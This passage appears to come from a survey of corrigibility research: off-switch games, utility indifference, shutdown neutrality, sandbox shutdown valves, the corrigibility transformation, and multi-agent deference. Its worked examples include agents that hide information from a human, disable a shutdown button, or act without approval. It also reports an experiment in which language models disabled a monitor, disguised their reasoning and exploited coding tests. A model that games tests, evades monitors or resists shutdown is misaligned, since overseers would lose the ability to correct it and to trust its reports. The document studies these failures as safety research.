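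In another of their examples, which is just as surprising, the agent waits in fewer cases when the human can no longer send it information.

### When full deference returns

Garber and colleagues give two conditions, each of which guarantees an optimal policy pair in which the agent always waits:

- The agent's observation reveals nothing about the state beyond what the human's observation already reveals. She does not have to know the whole state. The original off-switch game meets this condition, because the agent there has no information that she lacks.
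- The agent can send a different message, free of charge, for every observation it might receive.

In the file example, two messages are enough to meet the second condition. The agent reports the code type, the human compares it with her version, and the expected payoff reaches 2.

The same results hold with the roles reversed. If the human can tell the agent everything she has observed, there is an optimal pair in which the agent never waits. In the file example, she could report her version and let the agent decide, which also yields 2. With full communication in both directions, the agent can therefore defer without lowering the payoff, but the payoff alone gives it no reason to do so.

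### If the human learns nothing from being asked

In the file example, the human can infer that the code is modern whenever the agent asks her. In an optimal pair of policies, the agent's waiting can serve as a signal in this way, but only if the human understands the agent's policy. Finding a good pair is also hard, because deciding whether any pair reaches a given payoff is NP-complete in this game.

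*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* describes what can happen if the human doesn't read the agent's question as a warning. A warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf, and its sensors show a failing bracket that the operator cannot see. Taking the item is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let the robot continue even if it asked. Asking would reduce the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot takes the item without asking, and the load falls.

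If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she can tell from the question alone that she should stop it. The robot may be unsure of her priorities, but asking is worthwhile if the chance that she would want it to stop is above about 12% (100/840). That threshold does not depend on how likely she thought a hazard was.

The robot in this model can only proceed or ask. If it could also switch itself off, it might prevent the accident without the human's help. If the situation repeats, she may learn from the accidents, or from a question she ignored the first time.

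Garber and colleagues study a human who never treats the agent's question as evidence, in which case more information can make the result worse. Suppose there are three equally likely cases, and the agent sees whether its code is type A or type B.

| Case | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

A human who can tell all three cases apart allows only case 1, and the expected payoff is 1/3. If she cannot tell case 1 from case 2, she allows both, because their average payoff is positive. The agent then waits with type A and switches itself off with type B, which raises the expected payoff to 1/2. An agent that could choose what she sees would therefore have a reason to hide the difference between cases 1 and 2 from her.

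### Hiding information for the human's benefit

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study this incentive in assistance games where both players see only part of the world. An action interferes with the human's observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the immediate reward but would give the human a more informative signal. They find that any of three conditions can give an agent a reason to interfere, even if it shares the human's objective.

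A user is choosing a version of a software package from a list. The agent knows which versions will not work with her other software but cannot tell her. Its best policy is to remove those versions from the list.

**The agent needs to learn what the human wants, and she considers only the immediate reward of each choice.** She is choosing between two computers, both built around ordinary processors. Later, the agent will have to choose for her between an ordinary computer and one with graphics processors. If it makes one of her two current options look like a graphics machine, it can learn from her choice which kind she prefers.

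**She makes errors like the softmax human's.** One of two settings is better than the other, by 1 or 7 with equal probability. She learns which is better and by how much from a full manual, but only which is better from a summary. With β = 1, she gets about 3.86 on average after reading the manual and 3.93 after reading the summary. She does worse with the manual because she errs most when she learns that the difference is only 1.

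If the agent can send the human messages freely and without limit, it has no need to interfere under the first condition. If the human can also send messages back, the agent has no need to interfere under the second condition either. The third condition can arise even when neither player has anything to tell the other. Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter in practice even where an agent can send text, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

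Whether the human loses information also depends on whether she knows the agent's policy. If she knows that the agent removes exactly the versions that will not work, she can infer from the shortened list which versions will. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal policy pair in which the agent's policy as a whole does not interfere, but that pair may require the human to communicate in ways that real people would not. In the second example, she would have to encode her view of graphics machines in her choice between two ordinary machines.

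A human who knows the agent's policy can also keep her beliefs calibrated, so the researchers avoid calling the interference deception. It may still leave her less certain than she would otherwise have been.

They also simulated a shopper choosing among five products and an agent that could hide products from her. Each product's value was the sum of two attributes. The shopper could see one, and for some products only the agent could see the other. When the agent had no private information, hiding anything lowered the payoff. With more private information, it did better by hiding more products, but only up to a point, because hiding a product also wasted what the shopper knew about it. When her choices were close to random, the best policy was to hide four of the five.

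An agent that does this lets the shopper make the final choice but has already decided what that choice will be. The agent could still pass the narrow test of corrigibility.

### If the objective may be wrong

An optimal policy pair maximises the human's payoff by definition. So on one reading, an agent that runs legacy code without asking is serving her well, and requiring it to wait would reduce her expected payoff from 1.75 to 1.

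On the other reading, the same behaviour is unsafe. Garber and colleagues point out that the model's payoff may be only the closest match to what the human acts to maximise, and may leave out some of what she wants. The two readings differ over whether the common-payoff assumption holds, which here means that the number the agent maximises is what the outcome is really worth to her.

In the file example, suppose that running legacy code on version 1.0 also erases a folder the human needs. Running it is then worth −12 to her, but the agent still values it at +3. The agent runs the code as before, so her true expected payoff is (−12 − 1 + 5)/4 = −2. If the agent always waited, she would stop everything on version 1.0 and still get 1. Compared with waiting, bypassing her gains 0.75 if the agent's objective is right and loses 3 if it is wrong in this way. A designer who puts the chance of such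 an error above 20% should make the agent wait.

As with Carey's sign error, the danger is that the agent assigns too low a probability to a mistake. Here, if it assigned the mistake a probability above about 13%, it would switch itself off on seeing legacy code.

Filtering helps the user under the same assumption, that the agent has the right objective, because the agent then removes the versions that will not work. If the objective is faulty, the agent may conceal the version she needs, and she sees a shortened list in either case. Nayebi, who builds on the partially observable game, makes deference a separate part of the agent's objective.

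## Deference that does not depend on uncertainty about the objective

In the models described so far, an agent defers because the human may know something it does not. That reason disappears once the agent is certain about the objective, even if it is mistaken. Other designs build acceptance of correction into the agent's preferences, so it would defer even without doubts.

### Utility indifference

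Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010 that designers compensate an agent for being shut down, and Soares and colleagues developed the idea in 2015. Their agent has an ordinary utility function U_N for the case in which nobody presses its shutdown button, and a function U_S, which rewards shutting down, for the case in which somebody does. After a press it also receives a bonus that depends on its earlier action a:

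bonus(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

Suppose a cleaning robot expects 10 from U_N if nobody presses the button and 2 from U_S if somebody does. The bonus it receives after a press is the difference, 8. If the probability of a press is p, the robot expects (1 − p) × 10 + p × (2 + 8) = 10, whatever p is, so it has no reason to prevent or cause a press. This works for any U_N, so the robot need not share the human's goals or be unsure of its own.

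However, the robot plans as if nobody will ever press the button, so it places no value on a button that works. If repairing a broken one would use cleaning time worth 0.1, the robot expects 9.9 with the repair and 10 without it, so it leaves the button broken. As in Carey's games, it would take the button apart for even a tiny gain from the parts. It also has no reason to give its successors a button. Nayebi adds that indifference does nothing to make an agent honest.

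The formula can also give an agent a reason to cause a button press. Suppose a farming robot's harvest is worth 20 in a good year and 0 in a bad one, and both are equally likely, so the robot expects 10. If it arranges for someone to press the button in every bad year, the harvest averages 20 in the years without a press, and the bonus raises the bad years to 20 as well. To prevent this, the bonus must match what the robot would have harvested in that same year without a press. The robot then expects 10 again, but it has to work out what that harvest would have been.

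### What the shutdown problem should ask for

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that ordinary preferences make it hard for an agent to be neutral about shutdown. In his model, which Thorstad reviews, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. Thornley assumes that the agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead and does not mind tampering with the button as such. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects afterward.

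Thorstad does not dispute the proof, but he points out that nobody in the model asks the agent to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but prefers to drop it when he asks. A request can similarly change an agent's preferences. The request is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, and an agent that respects people's wishes may then object to tampering with the shutdown button even if it would not have objected before.

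Thorstad also examines a result by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, who assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. In an unfamiliar situation with one way to shut down and many ways to carry on, most of those functions favour carrying on. Thorstad replies that trained systems generalise better than this assumption implies. For example, a system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it has never encountered one.

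Thorstad therefore changes the problem in three ways:

- It covers only specified circumstances. For arguments about existential risk, these are cases in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.
- A request to shut down can take any form, so the model no longer needs a button.
- The agent may cause a request, because it could be good for an agent that is about to do great harm to prompt people to stop it.

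Under this version, an agent that ignores a pointless interruption has not failed. The third change has a drawback, since the 2015 condition was meant to rule out agents that do harm to get themselves switched off. Thorstad's argument about requests also assumes that the agent interprets them correctly, but Carey's agent with the sign error received a clear order to stop and took it for a mistake.

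### No preference about how long to run

Thornley's own solution is to build agents that prefer one run to another only if both last equally long. Such an agent prefers five coins to three when the runs are the same length, but has no preference between a short run and a long one.

Having no preference is different from being indifferent. An indifferent agent will choose the long run as soon as it offers one extra coin, but an agent with no preference need not, just as a person torn between two careers may remain torn after one salary rises slightly. A forum version of *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* argues that an agent with no preference between run lengths will not spend resources to make one length more likely than another, and so will not spend them on resisting shutdown.

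Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents to behave this way. Each agent collects coins on a grid and can press a button that delays the end of the run. Its reward is the share it collects of the coins available in a run of that length. The reward shrinks each time the agent repeats a run length within a series of runs.

In a simplified version, suppose each earlier run of the same length multiplies the reward by 0.9 and the agent always collects every coin it can. Over four runs, always choosing the longer length earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44. Choosing between the two lengths at random each time earns 3.71 on average, so the agent learns to randomise.

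The researchers measure the agent's *usefulness* and *neutrality*. Usefulness is the average share of the possible coins that the agent collects, given the length of each run. Neutrality is the entropy of the lengths it chooses. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent picks each half the time and about 0.47 if it picks one 90% of the time. The trained agents learned to be both useful and neutral.

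*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this behaviour carries over to new situations. On a test set, agents trained with the new reward scored 11% higher on usefulness than ordinarily trained agents with the learning method PPO, and 18% higher with a related method, A2C. A language model trained with this reward reached the maximum score for usefulness and nearly the maximum for neutrality. According to a LessWrong summary of the experiments, *Towards shutdownable agents*, the trained agents were also significantly less likely to give something up to influence when shutdown happened.

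A neutral agent in these grids still presses the delay button about half the time when it loses nothing by doing so. The proposal also assumes that an agent that chooses at random in training will refuse to give anything up for a longer run in deployment. The last result supports this assumption, but only in the researchers' own tests.

Thorstad's main objection is that neutrality reduces performance. If a short run offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100, an ordinary agent always presses the delay button and collects 100. A neutral agent collects 50.5 on average, yet still gets the maximum usefulness score because it always does as well as possible for the length of its run. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues recognise this gap between their measure and everyday usefulness. The gap matters most when an agent has to stay on to be helpful, as when a robot should charge its battery before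 a long task.

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Rubi Hudson objects that the approach does not ensure corrigibility either. An agent that compares only courses of events of equal length can plan as if it were certain to survive a shutdown command, even when the chance of that is tiny.

### A goal of being shut down

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers making shutdown the agent's main goal, which deliberately breaks the condition that an agent should not seek its own shutdown. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an early example, in which the reward is zero in a state of permanent shutdown and negative everywhere else. The best policy is to shut down as soon as possible, which is fairly safe but not very useful.

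Conitzer's answer is to make shutdown difficult to reach. The agent works inside two nested sandboxes, with a shutdown button between them. The outer sandbox should be as strong as possible. The agent pursues its secondary goal of helping people unless it becomes capable enough to escape the inner sandbox, in which case it presses the button.

The inner sandbox needs an exit for every capability that would worry its designers. For example, they could set up a public web page that shuts the agent down as soon as anyone visits it. An agent that gained free access to the web, or learned to manipulate people into visiting pages for it, would use the page to switch itself off. The shutdown would not depend on people noticing the danger or being willing to give up a profitable system.

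Conitzer sketches a proof that developers will never build a dangerous AI if four assumptions hold for every dangerous level of capability:

1. Some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test an AI between those two levels before they build a stronger one.
3. That AI escapes and presses the button immediately.
4. Developers then stop building stronger AIs.

The proof is short and is meant to show how much the proposal assumes. Developers might miss a dangerous capability, or respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again. The agent might make large changes to the world to ensure that it stays off. It might also waste effort trying to escape. If shutdown is worth as much to it as 100 units of its task and each attempt uses 1 unit, it will keep trying as long as the chance of success is above 1%. Conitzer thinks designers could get it to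 give up soon.

Some decision theories tell an agent to consider what its own choice implies about the choices of similar agents. Under such a theory, one of these agents might help other AIs shut down before shutting down itself, because its choice to help is evidence that they are helping it too. Conitzer suggests that designers could avoid this by specifying that the agent should shut down without help from other AIs.

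### Five components in order of priority

Nayebi starts from a negative result. He argues that no single reward function can meet all five of the 2015 shutdown conditions in every environment where an agent can switch itself off, tamper with its reward or cause disasters that its reward function counts as good. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* therefore divides the agent's utility into five components, in order of priority:

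1. **Deference:** +1 for waiting, and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access:** a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if every message the agent sends is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. **Caution:** a penalty for changing how well someone could pursue a range of other goals afterwards.
5. **Task:** what the outcome is worth, which lies between −B and B.

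The agent maximises a weighted sum, with the weights far enough apart that gains in the lower components cannot make up for a failure to defer. For example, if B is 10 and the weights are 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1, acting without approval loses 2 × 73 = 146 on deference. The agent could gain at most 84 + 41 + 20 = 145 from truthfulness, caution and the task, so it waits.

Nayebi's first theorem covers a single round of the partially observable off-switch game. The agent always waits and tells the truth, whatever each side knows and however often the human errs. This result does not depend on uncertainty about the objective, because the agent earns utility simply by waiting. As in the original game, the rules ensure that the human's decision to switch the agent off takes effect.

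The second component, as the paper defines it, adds nothing. A switch counts as working if pressing it leads to one of the states that follow a press, which is also true of a broken switch, so the penalty is always zero. To fix this, the definition would need an independent test of whether the agent is off.

An agent that always waits also asks about everything, which can burden the human more than it helps her, as with the household robot that asked about every small step. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent, so an agent can be corrigible without benefiting her, and vice versa. To guarantee that the human does not lose overall, he assumes that she stops every action she should expect to be worse than switching the agent off.

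A later theorem covers several rounds and allows for errors in what the agent has learned. It limits the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step, but its conditions are very restrictive:

- **The agent must care very little about the future.** The theorem requires three safety margins to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is the sum of the first four weights plus B times the fifth. One of these margins cannot exceed the fourth weight, and M is more than four times that weight, so γ must be below 1/9. Something worth 9 in the next round then counts for less than 1 now. Reinforcement learning often uses values close to 1.
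- **Errors must be tiny.** The limit on the probability of failure grows with the number of rounds. Over ten rounds with γ below 1/9, the formula multiplies the error by more than 400 million.
- **The guarantee of benefit allows no error at all.** It applies only if the expected task value in every safe round is at least B. Since B is also the maximum, the agent's task performance would have to be perfect, and the permitted error would then be zero.

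The theorem assumes that any new agents the original agent creates inherit all five components, but it does not show that the original would choose to pass them on. Nayebi also proves that if someone hacks an agent and replaces its values, no program can decide in every case whether the agent will ever misbehave. One could build an agent that misbehaves if and only if a particular computation ends, so such a program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. He argues that checking for misbehavior over a limited number of steps is feasible.

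Nayebi claims to give the first implementable framework for corrigibility, and says it meets all five conditions over many steps. But the theorems show that an agent with these components would defer in a single round, and they extend this result to several rounds only under the assumptions above. He describes the remaining work as ordinary machine learning, but it includes teaching a system to measure truthfulness and side effects accurately in long, open-ended tasks.

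### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson's transformation starts with almost any goal and produces a version that accepts changes. An agent is corrigible in this sense if its best actions would stay the same if updates through approved channels could never change its goal. Shutdown counts as one kind of update. The construction has three steps:

1. Let the agent refuse any update at no cost. It then has no reason to spend effort on preventing one in other ways.
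2. For each action, have it predict the total future reward under the original goal if it refused all updates. Give it this amount immediately, whether or not it actually refuses, plus a small bonus if it accepts.
3. Make it care only about this immediate reward.

Suppose a robot can walk straight to a target, with a 50% chance of receiving a shutdown request on the way, or take a detour to disable the signal. The target is worth 10 and the detour costs 1. With a bonus of 0.1, its options have these values:

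| Option | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Walk straight, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Detour, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the robot has an incentive to refuse shutdown. If designers removed the option to refuse but kept this goal, the robot would take the detour. Under the transformed goal, it walks straight to the target and shuts down if asked.

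Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and that the agent performs as well as before until the first request arrives. No other corrigible goal does better as measured by the original goal. For these results to hold, the original goal must not include its own preservation as an end in itself, and the effects of an action must not depend on which goal the agent has. In practice, the agent also needs accurate predictions of its future reward.

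The agent still has no positive reason to protect the channel through which people correct it. Hudson notes that disabling the channel must reduce the agent's utility at least slightly. If the detour to disable it brought a small gain instead, the agent would take the detour under the transformed goal, as it would under utility indifference. The goal would still count as corrigible by Hudson's definition, because the agent would make the same choice if updates could not change its goal.

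The method extends to agents that the original agent creates. Designers also let the original agent refuse updates on behalf of those agents, and they add a penalty for creating any agent that is not corrigible or would itself create incorrigible agents. The penalty must exceed the largest difference in value between any two actions. If values run from 0 to 10, a penalty of 11 is enough. Hudson proves that an agent with the resulting goal passes corrigibility on to the agents it creates, but he assumes a known list of the actions that create incorrigible agents. For the near future, he suggests listing actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

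In a grid experiment similar to the robot example, the transformation usually produced the intended behaviour, while the alternatives almost never did. Hudson also gave language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected that they intended to do this. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of attempts, averaged over three models. A prompt describing the transformed goal reduced this to 1%, and reduced attempts to disguise their reasoning from 17% to 0.1%.

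The models still exploited the tests in 92% of attempts. They had become easier to stop but no more honest about the task. Hudson points out that an agent may do considerable damage before anyone asks it to stop. The experiment also changed only the prompt, so it does not show that training would produce the same behaviour.

### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) leaves the trained agent unchanged and adds a layer that controls when it asks for help. At each step, the agent proposes an action. The layer then chooses whether to act or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the layer asks and she oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

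The main theorem gives a condition under which more autonomy that benefits the agent cannot harm the human. It has two parts:

- **The game is a Markov potential game.** This means that there is a single function, called the potential, which changes by exactly as much as a player's own value whenever that player alone changes its policy. The human's value is then the potential plus a remainder that depends only on the agent's policy.
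- **Being asked does not benefit the human in its own right.** When the agent switches from asking to acting, the remainder must not fall. Overman and Bayati call this the ask-burden assumption.

Suppose the agent gains 2 by acting instead of asking in some situation, so the potential also rises by 2. If the human's remainder rises by 0.5 because she has fewer questions to answer, she gains 2.5. But if she learns from the questions and her remainder falls by 3 without them, she loses 1 even though the agent gains. The theorem covers changes in one situation at a time, with the human's policy held fixed.

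If the two players have the same reward, both parts hold automatically and the theorem is almost trivial, because anything that benefits one player benefits the other. If each player's reward can differ from a common reward by up to κ, the human may lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 40, so small differences in reward can add up over a long task.

Overman and Bayati propose a shared reward with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. If any safe pair of policies exists, the pair with the lowest expected penalty for oversight is an equilibrium among the safe pairs. The designers must be able to specify which actions are unsafe, because the reward does not penalise any they leave out.

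The researchers tested this on a grid where the agent had learned its route before they added lava. The simulated human could recognise lava but did not know the way, so she replaced dangerous moves with random safe ones. Rule violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. At first, the agent and the human each intervened about half the time, and this fell to 28%.

A second experiment used 144 tasks in which an assistant uses tools such as email or smart locks. The game again reduced safety violations, but language models played both the agent and the human, so it is not yet known whether people would learn to cooperate in the same way.

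### Shared objectives and more than one agent

The designs differ in how much they require the agent to want what the human wants.

| Design | Shared objective needed? | Results for more than one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | no | none |
| No preference about length | no | none |
| Goal of being shut down | no | a remark that agents might help each other shut down, but no theorem |
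| Nayebi's five components | not for deference, but the task component must reflect what the human wants if she is to benefit | covers created agents by assuming that they inherit the components |
| Corrigibility transformation | no | a theorem for created agents, given a list of the actions that create incorrigible ones |
| Oversight Game | yes, at least through a common potential | none beyond one agent and one human |

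Designs that need no shared objective can still work when the designers specify the task wrongly, which is when people most need to correct an agent. However, they do not ensure that the agent does anything useful before anyone corrects it. The Oversight Game links the agent's gains to the human's, but a mistake in the shared reward affects both how the agent does the task and when it decides to ask the human.

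No theorem for these designs covers separately built agents that work for the same human. When an agent creates other agents, Nayebi's and Hudson's results cover whether it passes on its values, but not how the agents' choices affect one another.

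## Several agents under one human

A marketing manager may oversee two AI agents that each run a campaign for her. Even if each agent would wait for her decision when working alone, they may not both wait when working at the same time. Agrawal and colleagues show that whether they do depends on how the effects of their actions combine. They presented their model, a multi-agent off-switch game, at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents in May 2026.

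### The game for two agents

Each agent controls one action. The agents choose at the same time, without communicating, whether to act, wait or switch off. If an agent switches itself off, the human cannot have its action carried out later.

Let u₁ be the value to the human of agent 1's action if no other action goes ahead, and define u₂ in the same way for agent 2. If both actions go ahead, their combined value is f(u₁, u₂), where f is the *composition function*. For example, if one agent buys bread and the other buys cheese, the two purchases may be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. If both agents order a cake for the same party, the cakes are worth less than that sum.

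The human knows all these values and chooses among the outcomes the agents have left open. If agent 1 acts and agent 2 waits, she can choose action 1 alone or both actions. If both wait, she can choose either action, both or neither. She errs like the softmax human in the single-agent game. In the table, pick(a, b) is her average utility when she chooses between outcomes worth a and b, and f is short for f(u₁, u₂).

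| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | f | pick(u₁, f) | u₁ |
| **Agent 1 waits** | pick(u₂, f) | pick(0, u₁, u₂, f) | pick(0, u₁) |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | u₂ | pick(0, u₂) | 0 |

This is a common-payoff game, but the agents may have different beliefs about u₁ and u₂. Each agent evaluates its choices using its own beliefs and knows the other's beliefs.

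Agent 1 is *individually corrigible* if waiting is at least as good as its other two choices when agent 2 is off. This is the original off-switch game, and it involves only the last column of the table. The pair is *group corrigible* if it meets two conditions:

1. Both agents waiting is a Nash equilibrium.
2. In every pure equilibrium, each agent finds waiting at least as good as its other choices.

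The second condition makes the definition strict, because a group with even one bad equilibrium fails it. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues give the example of two nations whose AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. Each system gets 6 if both wait for their governments and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting is an equilibrium, but so is both acting, because a system that waited alone would get 2 instead of 3. The pair is therefore not group corrigible, even though each system would wait if the other were switched off. The example is only meant to build intuition, since the two systems have different payoffs and answer to different governments.

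Every failure in this model depends on the human making mistakes. A human who never errs always picks the best outcome available, and an agent that waits can only add to the outcomes she can choose from. So waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, whatever the other agent does and however the actions combine. Agrawal and colleagues state this for agents that already know u₁ and u₂, but the argument works for each possible pair of values separately, so it also covers agents that are unsure of these values or disagree about them.

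### When the effects add up

If the two actions do not affect each other, the composition function is additive, with f(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + u₂. An example is when one agent has the roses pruned and the other has a fence mended.

A softmax human who faces all four outcomes picks "both" with a probability proportional to exp((u₁ + u₂)/β), which equals exp(u₁/β) × exp(u₂/β). The sum over the four outcomes also splits into a product:

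1 + exp(u₁/β) + exp(u₂/β) + exp((u₁ + u₂)/β) = (1 + exp(u₁/β)) × (1 + exp(u₂/β)).

The probability that she picks both actions is therefore the probability that she would allow action 1 by itself, multiplied by the probability that she would allow action 2 by itself. She chooses as if she were making two separate decisions, so her average utility also splits into two parts:

pick(0, u₁, u₂, u₁ + u₂) = pick(0, u₁) + pick(0, u₂).

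The same is true of every other cell in the table. Agent 1's expected payoff is the sum of two amounts, one that depends only on its own choice and one that depends only on agent 2's choice. The second amount is the same for all of agent 1's options, so it cancels when agent 1 compares them.

For example, suppose agent 1 values acting alone at 3, waiting at 4 and switching off at 0. It expects agent 2 to subtract 2 by acting, add 1 by waiting and change nothing by switching off.

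| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | −2 | 1 | 0 |

Waiting beats acting by 1 in every column, so agent 1 has no reason to change its own choice even if it thinks agent 2's action is harmful.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that, with additive utilities, individual corrigibility is necessary and sufficient for group corrigibility. It is sufficient because an agent that would wait when alone will also wait whatever the other agent does. If each agent strictly prefers to wait, the only pure equilibrium is for both to wait. It is necessary because an agent that would rather act or switch off when alone would also rather do so when the other waits, so it is not an equilibrium for both to wait. The proof does not depend on Gaussian beliefs and extends to any number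 of agents.

However, the proof needs a human whose judgement of one action is unaffected by the other. In the earlier case with stakes of +10 and −10, acting is worth 2, and waiting is worth 5 if the human errs 10% of the time. Suppose she errs 45% of the time when two agents ask her. Each agent would still wait if it were alone. But if the other agent is already waiting, asking her as well is worth only 1.5, less than the 2 from acting, and it also makes her worse at judging the other action. The agent will therefore act, even though the utilities are additive.

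### What one agent adds to the other

For other composition functions, Agrawal and colleagues look at an agent's *marginal contribution*, which is what its action adds to the total, given what the other agent does. If agent 2 acts, agent 1's marginal contribution is

z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂.

Agent 1 then has these choices:

- **act**, which yields u₂ + z
- **wait**, which lets the human choose between u₂ + z and u₂
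- **off**, which yields u₂.

All three include u₂, so agent 1 can ignore it. The human's choice doesn't depend on u₂ either, because a softmax human responds only to the difference in value between two options, which is z here. This leaves the single-agent off-switch game with z in place of U. So when agent 2 acts, agent 1 waits if and only if an agent working alone would wait with an action worth z. The paper calls this the marginal contribution principle.

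With Gaussian beliefs, the agent's threshold from the single-agent game applies to z:

|mean of z| ≤ (variance of z) / (2β).

If utilities are additive, z is u₁, so agent 2's action changes nothing. With any other composition function, z may depend on both actions, and whether agent 1 waits can then depend on what it believes about agent 2's action.

The principle applies only when the other agent acts. If the other agent waits, the human may have four outcomes to choose from, and the comparison generally does not reduce to a single-agent game. The principle can therefore show that it is an equilibrium for both agents to act, but it is not enough on its own to show that it is an equilibrium for both to wait.

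### Two advertising campaigns

Agrawal and colleagues' main example is a firm with two possible advertising campaigns, each controlled by one agent. The marketing manager can stop a campaign unless its agent launches it without asking her. If both campaigns run, the firm gives 40% of its budget to campaign 1 and 60% to campaign 2, so

f(u₁, u₂) = 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂.

Each agent believes that its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and the other's −0.48, both with a standard deviation of 1. The manager knows the true values but errs like a softmax human with β = 1. Each cell below lists agent 1's expected payoff, then agent 2's.

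| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent would wait if the other were off, because waiting is worth 0.49 and acting is worth 0.48. The Gaussian threshold gives the same answer, since 0.48 is just below σ²/(2β) = 0.5.

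When both agents are active, however, both acting is the only pure equilibrium. If agent 2 waits, agent 1 prefers to act, since it expects 0.41 from acting and 0.39 from waiting. If agent 1 acts, agent 2 also prefers to act, since it expects 0.10 from acting and 0.03 from waiting. Neither can then gain by changing its choice alone. Yet both expect to do much better if both wait, with 0.39 for agent 1 and 0.40 for agent 2. This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which players who each choose what is best for themselves end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

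Agrawal and colleagues explain that if Agent 1 waits, the manager can run only the other campaign, which Agent 1 expects to lose money. A manager who never made mistakes would do this only if it was the best choice, but this manager sometimes makes them. Agent 1 therefore launches its own campaign so that the other one does not get the whole budget.

The marginal contribution principle confirms this. If campaign 2 is going ahead, launching campaign 1 moves 40% of the budget to it, so agent 1's marginal contribution is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ − u₂ = 0.4(u₁ − u₂). Under agent 1's beliefs:

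- The mean is 0.4 × (0.48 + 0.48) = 0.384.
- The variance is 0.4² × (1 + 1) = 0.32.
- The threshold is 0.32/2 = 0.16.

The mean is well above the threshold, so agent 1 acts. Its expected gain from acting is a fifth lower than when it works alone, down from 0.48 to 0.384, but the variance is about two-thirds lower, and the threshold has fallen with it. Only part of the budget moves, so less is at stake and the manager is less reliable. Agent 2 also acts, because its mean of 0.576 is above its threshold of 0.36.

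The failure does not depend on both agents being very close to the threshold when alone, as they are here. If the means are m for an agent's own campaign and −m for the other's, agent 1 acts in response to agent 2 acting when 0.8m is more than 0.16, and agent 2 acts in response to agent 1 acting when 1.2m is more than 0.36. Both acting is therefore an equilibrium whenever m is above 0.3, while each agent remains individually corrigible up to m = 0.5. It may not be the only equilibrium, since a plot in the paper shows that both acting and both waiting are equilibria for some beliefs of this kind.

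The equilibrium also depends on the manager's reliability. When the means are 0.48 and −0.48 and β is below 0.625, agent 2 waits if agent 1 acts, so both acting is no longer an equilibrium.

### Agents that agree

The two agents in the example disagree about both campaigns, but group corrigibility can fail without disagreement. If agent 2 adopts agent 1's beliefs, both agents think campaign 1 is worth 0.48 on average and campaign 2 is worth −0.48. The first number in each cell of the advertising table then applies to both. The only pure equilibrium is now for agent 1 to wait and agent 2 to switch itself off, which is worth 0.49 to both. Agent 2 would wait if it were alone, but it now expects 0.49 from switching off and only 0.39 from waiting.

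This still violates group corrigibility, because agent 2 prefers switching off to waiting. It is a milder failure than both agents acting, since the manager keeps control of campaign 1 and nothing goes ahead without her approval. But she loses the chance to run campaign 2, even if it would have been profitable.

Agents that agree may also act without asking. Agrawal and colleagues consider a composition function with a constant bonus c for acting together:

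f(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + u₂ + c.

If the other agent acts, an agent's marginal contribution is the value of its own action plus c. With σ = β = 1, an agent working alone waits if its mean is between −0.5 and 0.5. If the other agent acts, this range becomes −0.5 − c to 0.5 − c. In the paper's example, c is 0.15 and agent 1's mean is 0.4, so the mean of its marginal contribution is 0.55 and agent 1 acts.

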